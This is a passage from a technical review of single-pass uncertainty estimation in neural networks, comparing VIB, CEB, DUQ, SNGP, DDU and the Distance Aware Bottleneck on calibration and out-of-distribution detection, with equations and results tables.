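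A temperature of 100 made mistakes much harder to detect, and the formula above may explain why. Suppose that a network sorts pictures into ten classes. For an ambiguous picture, it gives two classes a logit of 10 and the rest 0. For another picture, it gives one class a logit of 5 and the rest 0. At T = 1, the ambiguous prediction is split almost evenly between two classes and has an entropy of about 1 bit, while the other has about 0.5 bits. But the variance of the logits is 16 for the ambiguous picture and 2.25 for the other, so at a high temperature the ambiguous prediction has the lower entropy and appears more certain.

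The experiment covers one small dataset. Its results come from a single VIB network, so they cannot show how the scores change with β. Apostolopoulou and colleagues later found VIB weak at OOD detection on CIFAR-10.

### What a second score adds

The rate and the entropy can give different indications of uncertainty for the same picture, as with the long-handled handbag. Alemi and colleagues looked at more such cases in a version with only two features, which let them map the feature space. They gave it 10,000 ordinary test pictures and the same pictures flipped vertically. The ten pictures with the highest rates lay either near class boundaries or far from the dense regions of r(z).

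Only five of those ten images were flipped. Two others showed two pairs of trousers instead of one, which is rare in the dataset, and the network classified both correctly. Two more were unusual coats, and the last was labelled a sandal but classified as a sneaker. A high rate can therefore indicate an unusual member of a known class as well as an input from outside the training distribution, and it does not imply that the prediction is wrong.

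An ambiguous item has a low rate but high entropy. A person sorting clothes could deal with it by choosing between two labels, whereas they would first have to check whether a high-rate item belonged in the collection at all.

Some errors go undetected by both scores. Alemi and colleagues examined the pictures that the network misclassified most confidently and judged that, for most of them, the test label was arguably wrong rather than the prediction.

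Their own results suggest that ordinary networks can distinguish unusual inputs from ambiguous ones, although they write that such networks cannot. A user can compute the baseline's entropy twice from the same logits, at T = 1 to look for mistakes and at T = 100 to look for unfamiliar inputs, with almost no extra computation. VIB outperforms this pair of scores only on some of the OOD tests.

### Measuring the calibration gain

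Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, measured calibration on four image datasets and a set of heart recordings. They trained VIB with fifteen values of β and kept the value with the lowest ECE on validation data. The table gives the test ECE in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Temperature scaling | VIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
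| FashionMNIST | 8.72 | 1.03 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.66 | 1.97 | 2.58 |
| House numbers | 7.06 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Heart recordings | 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.82 |
| Average | 6.04 | 1.62 | 1.72 |

These results confirm that VIB improves calibration, by a large margin on three of the four image datasets. But temperature scaling did better on all four, and it needs one trained network instead of fifteen. VIB's good average depends on the heart recordings, where temperature scaling made calibration worse.

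Kudo and colleagues also propose a variant that trains once without β and sets the compression afterwards. Its average ECE was 4.43% with β = 0 and 1.02% with β tuned on the validation data, the best average of any method they tested. Raising β in this variant adds noise to the features and multiplies the average logits by 1 − β, the same scaling as a temperature of 1/(1 − β). The trained encoder stays the same, so the improvement cannot come from learning to drop irrelevant detail, and softer probabilities seem to be enough to produce it.

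### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB's penalty covers all the information that the features carry about the input, including the part that identifies the label. The cross-entropy term rewards that same part, so the two terms pull against each other. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only I(X;Z|Y), the detail that distinguishes inputs of the same class:

minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y)

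With exact information terms, the CEB objective would be equivalent to the original bottleneck objective, which was expressed earlier as (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y). Dividing that expression by β and reversing the sign gives the CEB objective with γ = 1/β − 1, so γ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. Fischer's settings appear below as the equivalent β.

The practical difference lies in the bound. CEB replaces the single r(z) with a learned reference distribution r(z|y) for each class:

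I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log r(z|y)]

In the earlier two-class example, a typical input has a rate of 1.14 nats under VIB. Under CEB, the penalty is zero because each class's reference distribution can match the features of that class exactly. CEB penalises differences within a class but not the separation between classes. A penalty of zero therefore guarantees that no within-class detail remains, whereas VIB's average rate cannot fall below the label information.

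*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) describes CEB as a tighter approximation to the information bottleneck than VIB. *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites a proof by Geiger and Fischer that this holds under certain conditions but not in general.

CEB's penalty cannot be used directly as an uncertainty score because computing it requires the label. For his tests, Fischer therefore fitted a separate mixture of 240 Gaussians to the features, without letting it influence the network, and used it as r(z) to compute the rate.

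### What CEB changed

Fischer trained 60 networks on FashionMNIST. Four were ordinary, and the rest used VIB or CEB, with four networks for each method at each of seven compression strengths. All had the same small residual architecture with four features and no other regulariser. Every type of network whose calibration he plotted went from underconfident to overconfident during training. Good calibration on this dataset required strong compression. VIB and CEB ended only slightly overconfident at β = 0.5, but were nearly as overconfident as the ordinary network at β ≈ 0.12.

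Fischer and Alemi extended the calibration test to ImageNet. They added fixed-size noise to the features just before the last layer and learned one average feature vector per class. For each of six network designs, they compared an ordinary network with the CEB network closest in accuracy, so that accuracy differences could not explain differences in calibration. CEB had the lower ECE in all six pairs, on clean images and at five levels of corruption.

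They removed the noise at test time, so this improvement cannot come from averaging over an ensemble of decoder predictions. It fits the overfitting argument better. But they compared CEB only with ordinary training, and temperature scaling also improves calibration on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.48% to 1.86%.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports better calibration on shifted data. On coloured digits, where colour is an unreliable clue to the label, a stronger bottleneck penalty improved both accuracy and ECE. This test favours compression because colour is known to be misleading and should be discarded.

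Fischer's results on OOD detection are less favourable to strong compression. On random noise, the entropy of the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.935. The rate had an AUROC of 1.000 for CEB at β = 0.5 and for VIB at β ≈ 0.018. For VIB at β = 0.5, its AUROC was only 0.571, barely better than chance. The mildly compressed VIB network also scored 1.000 on MNIST digits, on vertical flips and on pictures altered slightly to cause misclassification.

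Fischer's figures for the strongly compressed networks on MNIST and vertical flips are inconsistent, so they should be treated with caution. On MNIST, for example, CEB's reported AUROC is 0.944, but its false positive rate of 0.1% at 95% true positives implies an AUROC of at least 0.949. The noise results do not have this problem.

Fischer attributes VIB's failure at β = 0.5 to lost label information, since those networks also classified less accurately. He concludes that keeping less than the minimum necessary information harms OOD detection, but keeping more may not. At this β, both VIB and CEB were well calibrated, but CEB detected random pixels as OOD and VIB did not.

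## The case that features must keep more information about the input

The main objection to compression is that it can encourage feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. The classification loss does not reward keeping details that do not help predict the label, and a penalty on I(X;Z) discourages keeping them. But those details may be all that distinguishes an unfamiliar input from the training data.

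### Why no score can undo collapse

The rate, the entropy of the prediction, the distance to a class centre and the density in feature space all depend on an input x only through its feature distribution p(z|x), so each can be written as s(x) = F[p(z|x)] for some function F. If a familiar input a and an unfamiliar input b have p(z|a) = p(z|b), then s(a) = s(b) for every F, and a better decoder or density model cannot separate the two inputs.

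Partial collapse also limits every score computed from the features. Suppose that the features of a share c of the unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. On average, a score ranks these inputs above a random familiar input only half the time, so its AUROC is at most 1 − c/2. If c is 40%, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.8.

A classifier that sorts crockery into cups and plates illustrates how the penalty encourages this. Shape alone determines the label, and each object has one of four glazes, regardless of shape. As with the cat and dog pictures, the bottleneck objective favours recording only the information that determines the label, so for any positive β, features that record only shape score higher than features that also record the glaze. If the classifier is then given a cup covered in fur, a shape-only encoder assigns it the feature distribution of an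 ordinary cup, so both its rate and its entropy look normal.

With β = 0, an encoder that also records the glaze scores equally well, so an ordinary classifier may keep or lose that information. This is why collapse also affects networks without a bottleneck.

The argument does not prove that compression causes collapse, because I(X;Z) is an average over training inputs. If every training object had the same glaze, the penalty would be no higher for an encoder that responds to fur, since the training data would contain no surface variation to record. Recording four glazes also does not guarantee a distinct response to fur, because the encoder might treat fur as one of the four.

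The term "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced DUQ. The paper also describes a case in which it is unclear whether a detector should respond. Two input variables, x₁ and x₂, each follow a standard Gaussian, and the label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best classifier ignores x₂. In the input (1, 1000), x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from its mean. A doctor would want a warning if x₂ were a medical measurement, but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The training data could be identical in both cases, so deciding whether to warn requires outside knowledge.

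### Tying feature distances to input distances

One remedy requires distances between features to follow distances between inputs. For a feature extractor f and any two inputs, the condition is

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues), which introduced DDU, describes the lower bound as sensitivity and the upper bound as smoothness. The lower bound prevents collapse. If K_L is 0.5, two images that are 10 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would harm generalisation.

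No network can meet the lower bound everywhere if it has fewer features than input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and any continuous function that reduces them to 512 features must map some different images to the same features. The methods can therefore only aim for sensitivity around realistic images.

**DUQ.** The network compares an input's features with a learned centroid e_c for each class c:

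K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a value of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the largest value. Unlike softmax probabilities, the values need not add up to one, so an input can score close to zero for every class.

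Training pulls features towards the right centroid and away from the others, but this does not stop unfamiliar inputs from landing on a centroid too. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty with weight λ:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The penalty discourages the output from responding too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. A one-sided version, which limits only strong responses, would allow a function that gives every input the same output. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested both versions on two interlocking crescents of points. The two-sided penalty confined certainty to the crescents, while the one-sided penalty left areas of false certainty away from the data, much as having no penalty did.

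They call their explanation for this "speculative", because collapse remains mathematically possible. The gradient of a single number points in one direction in the input space. The penalty makes the output change along that direction, but the output can stay flat in the other 3,071 directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

The measured effect also depends on the data. For separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network reached 0.906, so about two thirds of the gain only brought DUQ level with it. For separating FashionMNIST images from handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 at λ = 0.05 and 0.932 at λ = 0.5. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because images within each class vary more, which makes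 the network more likely to discard differences between them.

DUQ is also hard to train on many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and point to its separate yes-or-no loss for each class. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the same problem to noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes it to the gradient penalty and reports success after switching to spectral normalisation and tuning carefully.

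Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It takes much less computation than a gradient penalty, but it directly provides only the upper bound, because a matrix can have a largest singular value of 1 and still flatten other directions completely.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input h to its output g(h). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then

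(1 − c)‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≤ ‖[h₁ + g(h₁)] − [h₂ + g(h₂)]‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖h₁ − h₂‖

The shortcut carries the difference between two inputs forward, and g changes too little between them to cancel it. The limits on how much each block can shrink or stretch distances multiply from block to block. With c = 0.5, ten blocks guarantee only that the final distance is between about a thousandth of the original and about 58 times the original. The guarantee disappears if c reaches 1, and it does not cover layers that reduce the number of dimensions.

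SNGP uses spectral normalisation and replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process. The process starts with the same variance everywhere, and training examples reduce the variance nearby. With one noise-free example and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. It is zero at the example, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. SNGP approximates the process with a fixed set of random features, so the computation per prediction does not grow with the dataset. An exact Gaussian process would compare each input with every training example.

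DDU, by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and applies spectral normalisation to a residual network. After training, it runs the training set through the network once and fits a Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to the features of each class. A low total density marks an input as unfamiliar, while softmax entropy measures ambiguity between classes. DDU uses two scores because an ambiguous digit can lie in a dense part of feature space. DUQ cannot make this distinction reliably, because an input halfway between two centroids can look as unfamiliar as one far from all of them.

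The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two middle columns are AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 96.0% |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 94.6% |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 96.0% |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 96.0% |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 96.6% |

DDU is the only single-pass method here that beats plain softmax entropy on both tests without losing accuracy. Its advantage depends on the type of network. For networks trained on ImageNet and tested on unfamiliar photographs from ImageNet-O, DDU's density score reached 0.713 with a residual network but only 0.543 with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the difference to feature collapse. However, the comparison changes the whole architecture, so it doesn't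 isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, and they acknowledge that residual connections may help on their own.

Postels and colleagues found that, for distance-based methods, stronger regularisation did not correlate strongly with better OOD detection. They suspect that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how much images differ. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel, but the picture looks the same.

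### Preserving information without a distance

Postels and colleagues (2022) sort single-pass methods by how they counter collapse and how they compute uncertainty. The table lists the main methods. A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one with a computable density.

| Protection against collapse | Source of the score | Methods |
|---|---|---|
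| Feature distances follow input distances | Distance to a centroid | DUQ |
| Feature distances follow input distances | Gaussian process | SNGP |
| Feature distances follow input distances | Gaussian density | DDU |
| Features stay informative about the input | Gaussian density | MIR, DCU |
| Features stay informative about the input | Normalising flow | PostNet, invertible networks |

MIR adds a decoder that has to rebuild the input from the features. The bound that VIB uses for the label explains why this preserves information. With the input in place of the label, it becomes

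I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

If q(x|z) is a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the reconstruction, the last term is the negative squared error, up to scaling and a constant. Reducing the reconstruction error therefore raises a lower bound on I(X;Z), whereas VIB reduces an upper bound on it. Noise-free features of continuous inputs can already carry infinite information, so in practice reducing the error makes the input easier for a decoder to recover from them.

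DCU uses contrastive training. The program makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and the network learns to pick out the matching copy from all the images in a batch. Identifying one image among 1,024 takes ten bits of information, so larger batches require more detailed features, but they also need more memory. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so if they include recolouring, a change of colour may later go undetected.

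PostNet learns a density for each class during training and adds a term that discourages high densities. Invertible networks cannot lose information before the final classification step, but they restrict the network's design and are often unstable to train.

Even features that preserve all the information in the input would not guarantee a good uncertainty score. Suppose an invertible encoder stores shape at full scale but multiplies every measurement of texture by 0.001. Someone could recover the texture exactly, but a distance score that treats all features alike would barely rise for the fur-covered cup. A density model can also rate an unfamiliar dataset as more familiar than a familiar one, even when its features clearly distinguish the two.

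### What different layers record

*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) measures how the score changes with depth. A noise-free network computes its later layers from earlier ones, so the later layers cannot contain more information about the input. If keeping more information were enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, shallow layers should detect them best.

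They trained ordinary networks, fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class to the features of a chosen layer, and treated lower density as higher uncertainty. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests on an 18-layer residual network. It uses their layer numbering, which runs from 1 (shallowest) to 34 (deepest). STL-10 is another collection of object photographs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
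|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| House numbers | Rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |

Shallow layers were better in several cases, including random noise and CIFAR-10 images shown to the house-number network, but they were poor at detecting rotated house numbers. Postels and colleagues explain that shallow layers represent small local patterns, which change little when the whole image rotates.

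On the CIFAR-10 network, the density score from the shallowest layer had an AUROC of 0.042 for detecting house numbers. It ranked a random house number as more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 test image in about 96% of pairs. Information loss cannot explain this, because the layer distinguished the datasets very well, and reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.958. A user could not know in advance to reverse it, because the same score worked in the expected direction when the two datasets swapped roles.

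Postels and colleagues connect this to similar failures of generative models. Such failures are possible because a high-dimensional density can be highest where samples almost never fall. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, typical samples lie about 32 units from the centre, and the log density at the centre is about 500 nats higher than at those samples. A set of plainer images could lie near the centre of a more varied set's distribution and so receive higher density than that set's own members.

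Using the deepest layer raised the AUROC to 0.736, slightly above the ensemble's. Discarding low-level detail improved the score here, which is evidence against any general rule that more information is better.

### Adding a reconstruction loss

Postels and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly by adding the squared reconstruction error to the classification loss of two networks, one trained on digits and tested on clothing pictures, the other trained on house numbers and tested on STL-10. For both, the AUROC rose with the weight on reconstruction and with the quality of the rebuilt images. Even small weights raised the AUROC without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

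This is the best direct evidence for keeping more information, because only the extra loss changes while the network and scoring method stay the same. But neither test trained on CIFAR-10, so they do not show whether reconstruction helps where densities from shallow layers fail. Postels and colleagues add that using a shallower layer can give a similar boost without changing training.

The extra information also made the score harder to interpret near the training data. The tests used digits rotated in steps of 20° and house numbers with increasing amounts of added noise. Networks trained with different reconstruction weights lost accuracy at the same pace, so accuracy gave no basis for choosing between the weights. However, networks with larger weights generally separated the altered images from the originals more sharply. Without reconstruction, the scores behaved more like those of Monte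 Carlo dropout, and with a large weight they behaved more like those of a deep ensemble.

The right choice depends on what the uncertainty score is for. If a slightly rotated digit is still easy to classify, a high score correctly indicates that the image has changed but wrongly suggests a likely mistake. Postels and colleagues warn that tuning a network only for out-of-distribution detection can overfit its uncertainty to that task, and in their 2022 paper they found that most single-pass methods were poorly calibrated on shifted data.

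### Whether VIB preserves information

Some researchers describe VIB itself as a way to keep features informative. In 2020, Postels and colleagues listed it among methods that make features store more information about the input. The 2022 paper cites VIB's first uncertainty experiment in its category of informative representations. Apostolopoulou and colleagues, who developed the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), say they build on bottleneck methods "to avoid feature collapse" because these methods encourage informative features.

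The two papers offer little explanation. The 2020 paper notes that VIB pulls the features towards a prior distribution, r(z). The 2022 paper omits VIB from its table and from the approaches it describes. It defines informative methods as those that add a task requiring more information or prevent information loss by design, and VIB does neither.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues' own loss is the ordinary bottleneck objective with its sign reversed, so minimising it penalises information about the input. Suppose an encoder gives every training input of a class the same Gaussian and keeps the classes well apart. If the labels are unambiguous, the features keep all the label information and no other detail, so the encoder is optimal for any β between 0 and 1. It could also give every unfamiliar input one of those Gaussians without changing its loss. The objective can therefore reach its best possible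 value even when the features collapse completely.

Pulling features towards r(z) keeps the training features in a region whose density is easy to compute, so the rate can be used as a score, but nothing in the loss makes unfamiliar inputs land outside that region.

The loss does not force features to collapse either. In Fischer's tests, CEB separated random noise from clothing pictures perfectly even with strong compression. Apostolopoulou and colleagues instead attribute the weak results of earlier bottleneck methods on complex data to an overly crude representation of the training set.

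### Recovering discarded clues

A network can also keep its compressed features and get the missing detail from a second network. In *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao and Cao (2022) add a second network that learns clues about the label that the first did not need for its predictions. If the first network recognises dogs by their heads, for example, the second should learn to recognise them by their bodies.

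The first network is an ordinary trained classifier with outputs d, which stay fixed. The second has the same structure and produces outputs m, which the method adjusts to

c = m − ε[Σd + (mᵀd)m]

Here Σ is the covariance of the first network's outputs on the training data and ε is 0.001. The adjustment gives less weight to components that resemble d, and training makes c predict the label. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' softmax probabilities, and an input is treated as unfamiliar if its highest average probability is low. If both networks give a real dog a probability above 0.9 of being a dog, so does their average. If an object with only a doglike head gets 0.98 from one network and 0.10 from the other, the average is 0.54.

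Zhao and Cao tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 against eight other image collections. Their method's average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.787 for ordinary softmax confidence and 0.799 for the best other method that left the original network unchanged. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the average rose from 0.752 to 0.769. The gain requires two full networks, which removes much of the advantage of a single-pass method. Averaging two networks also forms a small ensemble, so comparisons with single networks cannot show how much of the gain comes from the recovered clues.

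The theory behind the method is flawed because Zhao and Cao assume that the two sets of clues share no information and that their label information adds up to the total, I(X;Y). If head and body each identify the species in a two-species task, each carries one bit about the label, but together they carry only one bit because they are redundant. Checking whether the clues agree is still useful, because an unfamiliar object may match one and not the other.

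### Choosing which information to keep

A recent method for graphs supports compression, but only of selected information. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its attributes are the words it contains and its links are citations. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, argue that a classifier becomes overconfident if it relies on attributes alone or links alone, because one can change while the other still looks normal. With X for the attributes, A for the links and Z for features computed from both, they split the label information into three parts:

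I(X,A;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) + I(A;Y|Z)

These are the joint part, the part found only in the attributes, and the part found only in the links. The equation holds if attributes and links are independent given Z, and also given both Z and the label. Wang and colleagues impose only the first condition, through a penalty, so the split is approximate.

TIDE trains separate networks for attribute-only, link-only and joint information, each with a VIB loss, and penalises overlap between them. The first two serve only to draw attribute-only and link-only clues away from the joint network, which is the only one used for prediction after training. The uncertainty score is the energy, −log Σ_y exp(f_y), where f_y is the logit for class y. The energy is low when at least one logit is large. TIDE also blends each node's energy with that of its neighbours.

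The table gives the AUROC as Wang and colleagues added each component. Cora is a citation network. In the Twitch data, the unfamiliar graphs describe users from other regions.

| Training | Cora | Twitch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.912 | 0.663 |
| VIB loss | 0.952 | 0.735 |
| VIB loss and independence penalty | 0.952 | 0.876 |
| Full method | 0.956 | 0.897 |

The bottleneck produced nearly all of the improvement on Cora, while the independence penalty contributed the most on Twitch, where attributes and links are more strongly correlated. The full method raised classification accuracy from 81.6% to 82.6% on Cora but lowered it from 70.8% to 68.6% on Twitch.

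Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a bottleneck widens the entropy gap between familiar and unfamiliar nodes. The proof shows that within-class detail falls towards zero on familiar data and cannot be lower on unfamiliar data. It does not establish that the network will be less confident on unfamiliar nodes, because an unfamiliar node that has collapsed has the same features as a familiar one. It therefore has the same logits and, before any blending with its neighbours, the same energy.

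The experiments show that compression can improve detection when it removes misleading clues and the remaining features respond to the shift. Whether they do depends on the label as well as the shift. The crockery labels depend on shape alone, so the network could still mistake a fur-covered cup for an ordinary one.

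## The case for compressing around several reference distributions

Proponents of a third position accept compression but argue that VIB summarises its training data too crudely. VIB scores an input by its distance from r(z), a single simple distribution that describes a varied training set badly. In the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), Apostolopoulou and colleagues therefore replace r(z) with a codebook, a small set of learned distributions, and score each input by its distance from them.

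### Why one reference distribution fits badly

Apostolopoulou and colleagues point out that a trainable r(z) becomes the centroid of the training inputs' feature distributions. It is the distribution from which their average KL divergence is smallest, just as the mean of a set of points is the point from which their average squared distance is smallest.

If r(z) can take any shape, the centroid is p(z), the average of all the feature distributions. If r(z) has to be a single Gaussian with independent features, the centroid matches the mean and variance of p(z) along each feature:

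m = (1/N) Σ_n μ_n

s² = (1/N) Σ_n [σ_n² + (μ_n − m)²]

The variance includes both the spread between the inputs' means and their noise, so the Gaussian must also cover any gaps between groups of inputs.

In the earlier two-class example, typical inputs had means of (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and standard deviations of 0.5. The best single Gaussian for them is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 1.25 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. Its density peaks halfway between the classes, where training inputs are rare. An input encoded at that midpoint with the usual noise is 0.40 nats from the reference distribution, while a typical training input is 0.80 nats away. The fixed Gaussian N(0, I) had the same weakness on this input, so training r(z) has not removed it.

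A mixture of Gaussians, like those in the first VIB uncertainty experiment and in Fischer's tests, can follow separate groups, but it is still one reference distribution because it combines its components into a single density before the comparison. DAB compares the input with each component separately.

### Rate-distortion theory

DAB's training objective comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) defines the rate-distortion function as the smallest amount of information that a compressed copy X̂ must carry about the original X to keep the average error within a limit D:

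R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

The distortion d measures the error of a copy. For coin flips, d can be 1 for a wrong flip and 0 for a right one. A perfect copy of a long sequence of fair flips needs one bit per flip. If the copy is allowed to get 11% of the flips wrong, half a bit per flip is enough.

In DAB, the items to compress are the feature distributions p(z|x), and the copy of each is one of k codes, q_1 to q_k. The distortion is the KL divergence from the feature distribution to the code:

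D_κ(x) = KL(p(z|x) ‖ q_κ(z))

The information term is I(X;K), where K is the chosen code. The quantity called the rate in VIB is the distortion in DAB. To avoid confusion, "distance" below means D_κ(x) and "code information" means I(X;K).

The original information bottleneck is also an extension of rate-distortion theory. As *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2024) explains, its distortion is a KL divergence that depends on what the compressed copy predicts about the label, whereas the classic theory fixes the error of each possible copy in advance. DAB also differs from the classic theory in that the encoder learns at the same time as the codes. The average distance can fall because the codes describe the features better, which improves the record of the training data, or because the encoder has moved different inputs together, which does not.

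### How DAB trains

Each input has assignment weights w_1(x) to w_k(x), which add up to one and divide the input among the codes. Each code also has an overall share π_κ, its average weight across the training set. In a form that resembles the VIB loss, the objective is

J = (1/N) Σ_n { E_z[−log q(y_n|z)] + β Σ_κ w_κ(x_n) D_κ(x_n) } + (β/α) I(X;K)

where the code information is

I(X;K) = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_κ w_κ(x_n) log [w_κ(x_n) / π_κ]

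As in VIB, β sets the strength of the whole penalty, and the new parameter α sets the balance between its two parts. A large α puts little penalty on code information, so each input can go almost entirely to its nearest code, while a small α penalises it heavily and keeps the weights close to the overall shares.

With the codes and shares fixed, the best weights have a closed form:

w_κ(x) = π_κ exp(−αD_κ(x)) / Σ_j π_j exp(−αD_j(x))

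Training alternates between four updates:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, holding the codebook fixed.
2. Recompute each input's assignment weights from its distances to the codes.
3. Set each code's share to the average weight that inputs give it.
4. Move each code to the centroid of the feature distributions, weighted by their assignments to that code.

For Gaussian codes, the last update uses the same mean and variance formulas as before, with weighted averages in place of plain ones. An input with a weight of 0.9 for a code counts nine times as much in that code's averages as an input with a weight of 0.1.

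The last three updates together perform soft clustering. None of them uses the labels directly, so a varied class can occupy several codes and two similar classes can share one. As with other alternating clustering methods, the updates can converge to a poor solution, for example one where two codes cover the same group of inputs and a third covers two groups.

### The score

After training, the uncertainty score is the expected distance from the codebook:

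s(x) = Σ_κ w_κ(x) D_κ(x)

Suppose an input is 1 nat from one code and 3 nats from another, the codes have equal shares, and α = 1. The exponentials e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻³ = 0.050 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the score is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24 nats. With α = 0.1, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45 and the score would be 1.90. With α = 5, the first code would get almost all the weight, and the score would be very close to 1, the distance to the nearest code.

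Another input might be 9 nats from the first code and 11 from the second. Its assignment weights are again 0.88 and 0.12, because they depend only on the gap between the distances. Like softmax probabilities, these weights can be the same for an input near the codes and one far from them. DAB avoids this problem by averaging the distances themselves, which gives this input a score of 9.24.

The next table uses the two-class example again, with one code for each class, equal shares and α = 1. Each code has the mean and standard deviations of its class's typical inputs. The last three columns give the distance in nats from the best single Gaussian, from an equal mixture of the two codes, and from the codebook.

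| Means | Standard deviations | Single Gaussian | Mixture | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.5 | 6.80 | 18.7 | 18 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 3.61 |

The codebook gives the typical input in the first row by far the lowest score. The very broad feature distribution in the last row, which had a rate of zero under N(0, I), now looks clearly unfamiliar. But the mixture also ranks all three unusual inputs above the typical one, so the improvement in this example comes from having two peaks. Comparing the input with each peak separately only widens the gap, which does not change the AUROC.

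The score needs no sampling if the features and codes are Gaussian. One run of the encoder gives the feature distribution, and a formula gives the k distances.

### Between VIB and no compression

With k = 1, the only code has weight 1 for every input. The code information is zero, the penalty is β KL(p(z|x) ‖ q_1(z)), and DAB is the same as VIB with a learned r(z). The uncertainty score is then VIB's rate.

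At the other extreme, k equals N, the number of training examples. Each input can then have its own code, identical to its feature distribution, so the distance between them is zero. If each input uses only its own code, the code information is log N, or 10.8 nats for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. This is a constant, so it does not push the encoder to discard anything. The codebook is then a list of the training examples, and a new input's score would depend mostly on its nearest neighbours in that list.

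For values of k in between, the amount of compression depends on α as well. For any assignment weights,

KL(p(z|x) ‖ Σ_κ π_κ q_κ(z)) ≤ Σ_κ w_κ(x) D_κ(x) + Σ_κ w_κ(x) log [w_κ(x) / π_κ]

The left side is the VIB rate with a mixture as r(z), and its average is at least I(X;Z). At α = 1, the right side, averaged over the training inputs, is DAB's penalty before multiplication by β. DAB then penalises an upper bound on I(X;Z), as VIB does, and adding codes does not exempt information from the penalty. When α is above 1, the penalty counts code information at less than its full amount.

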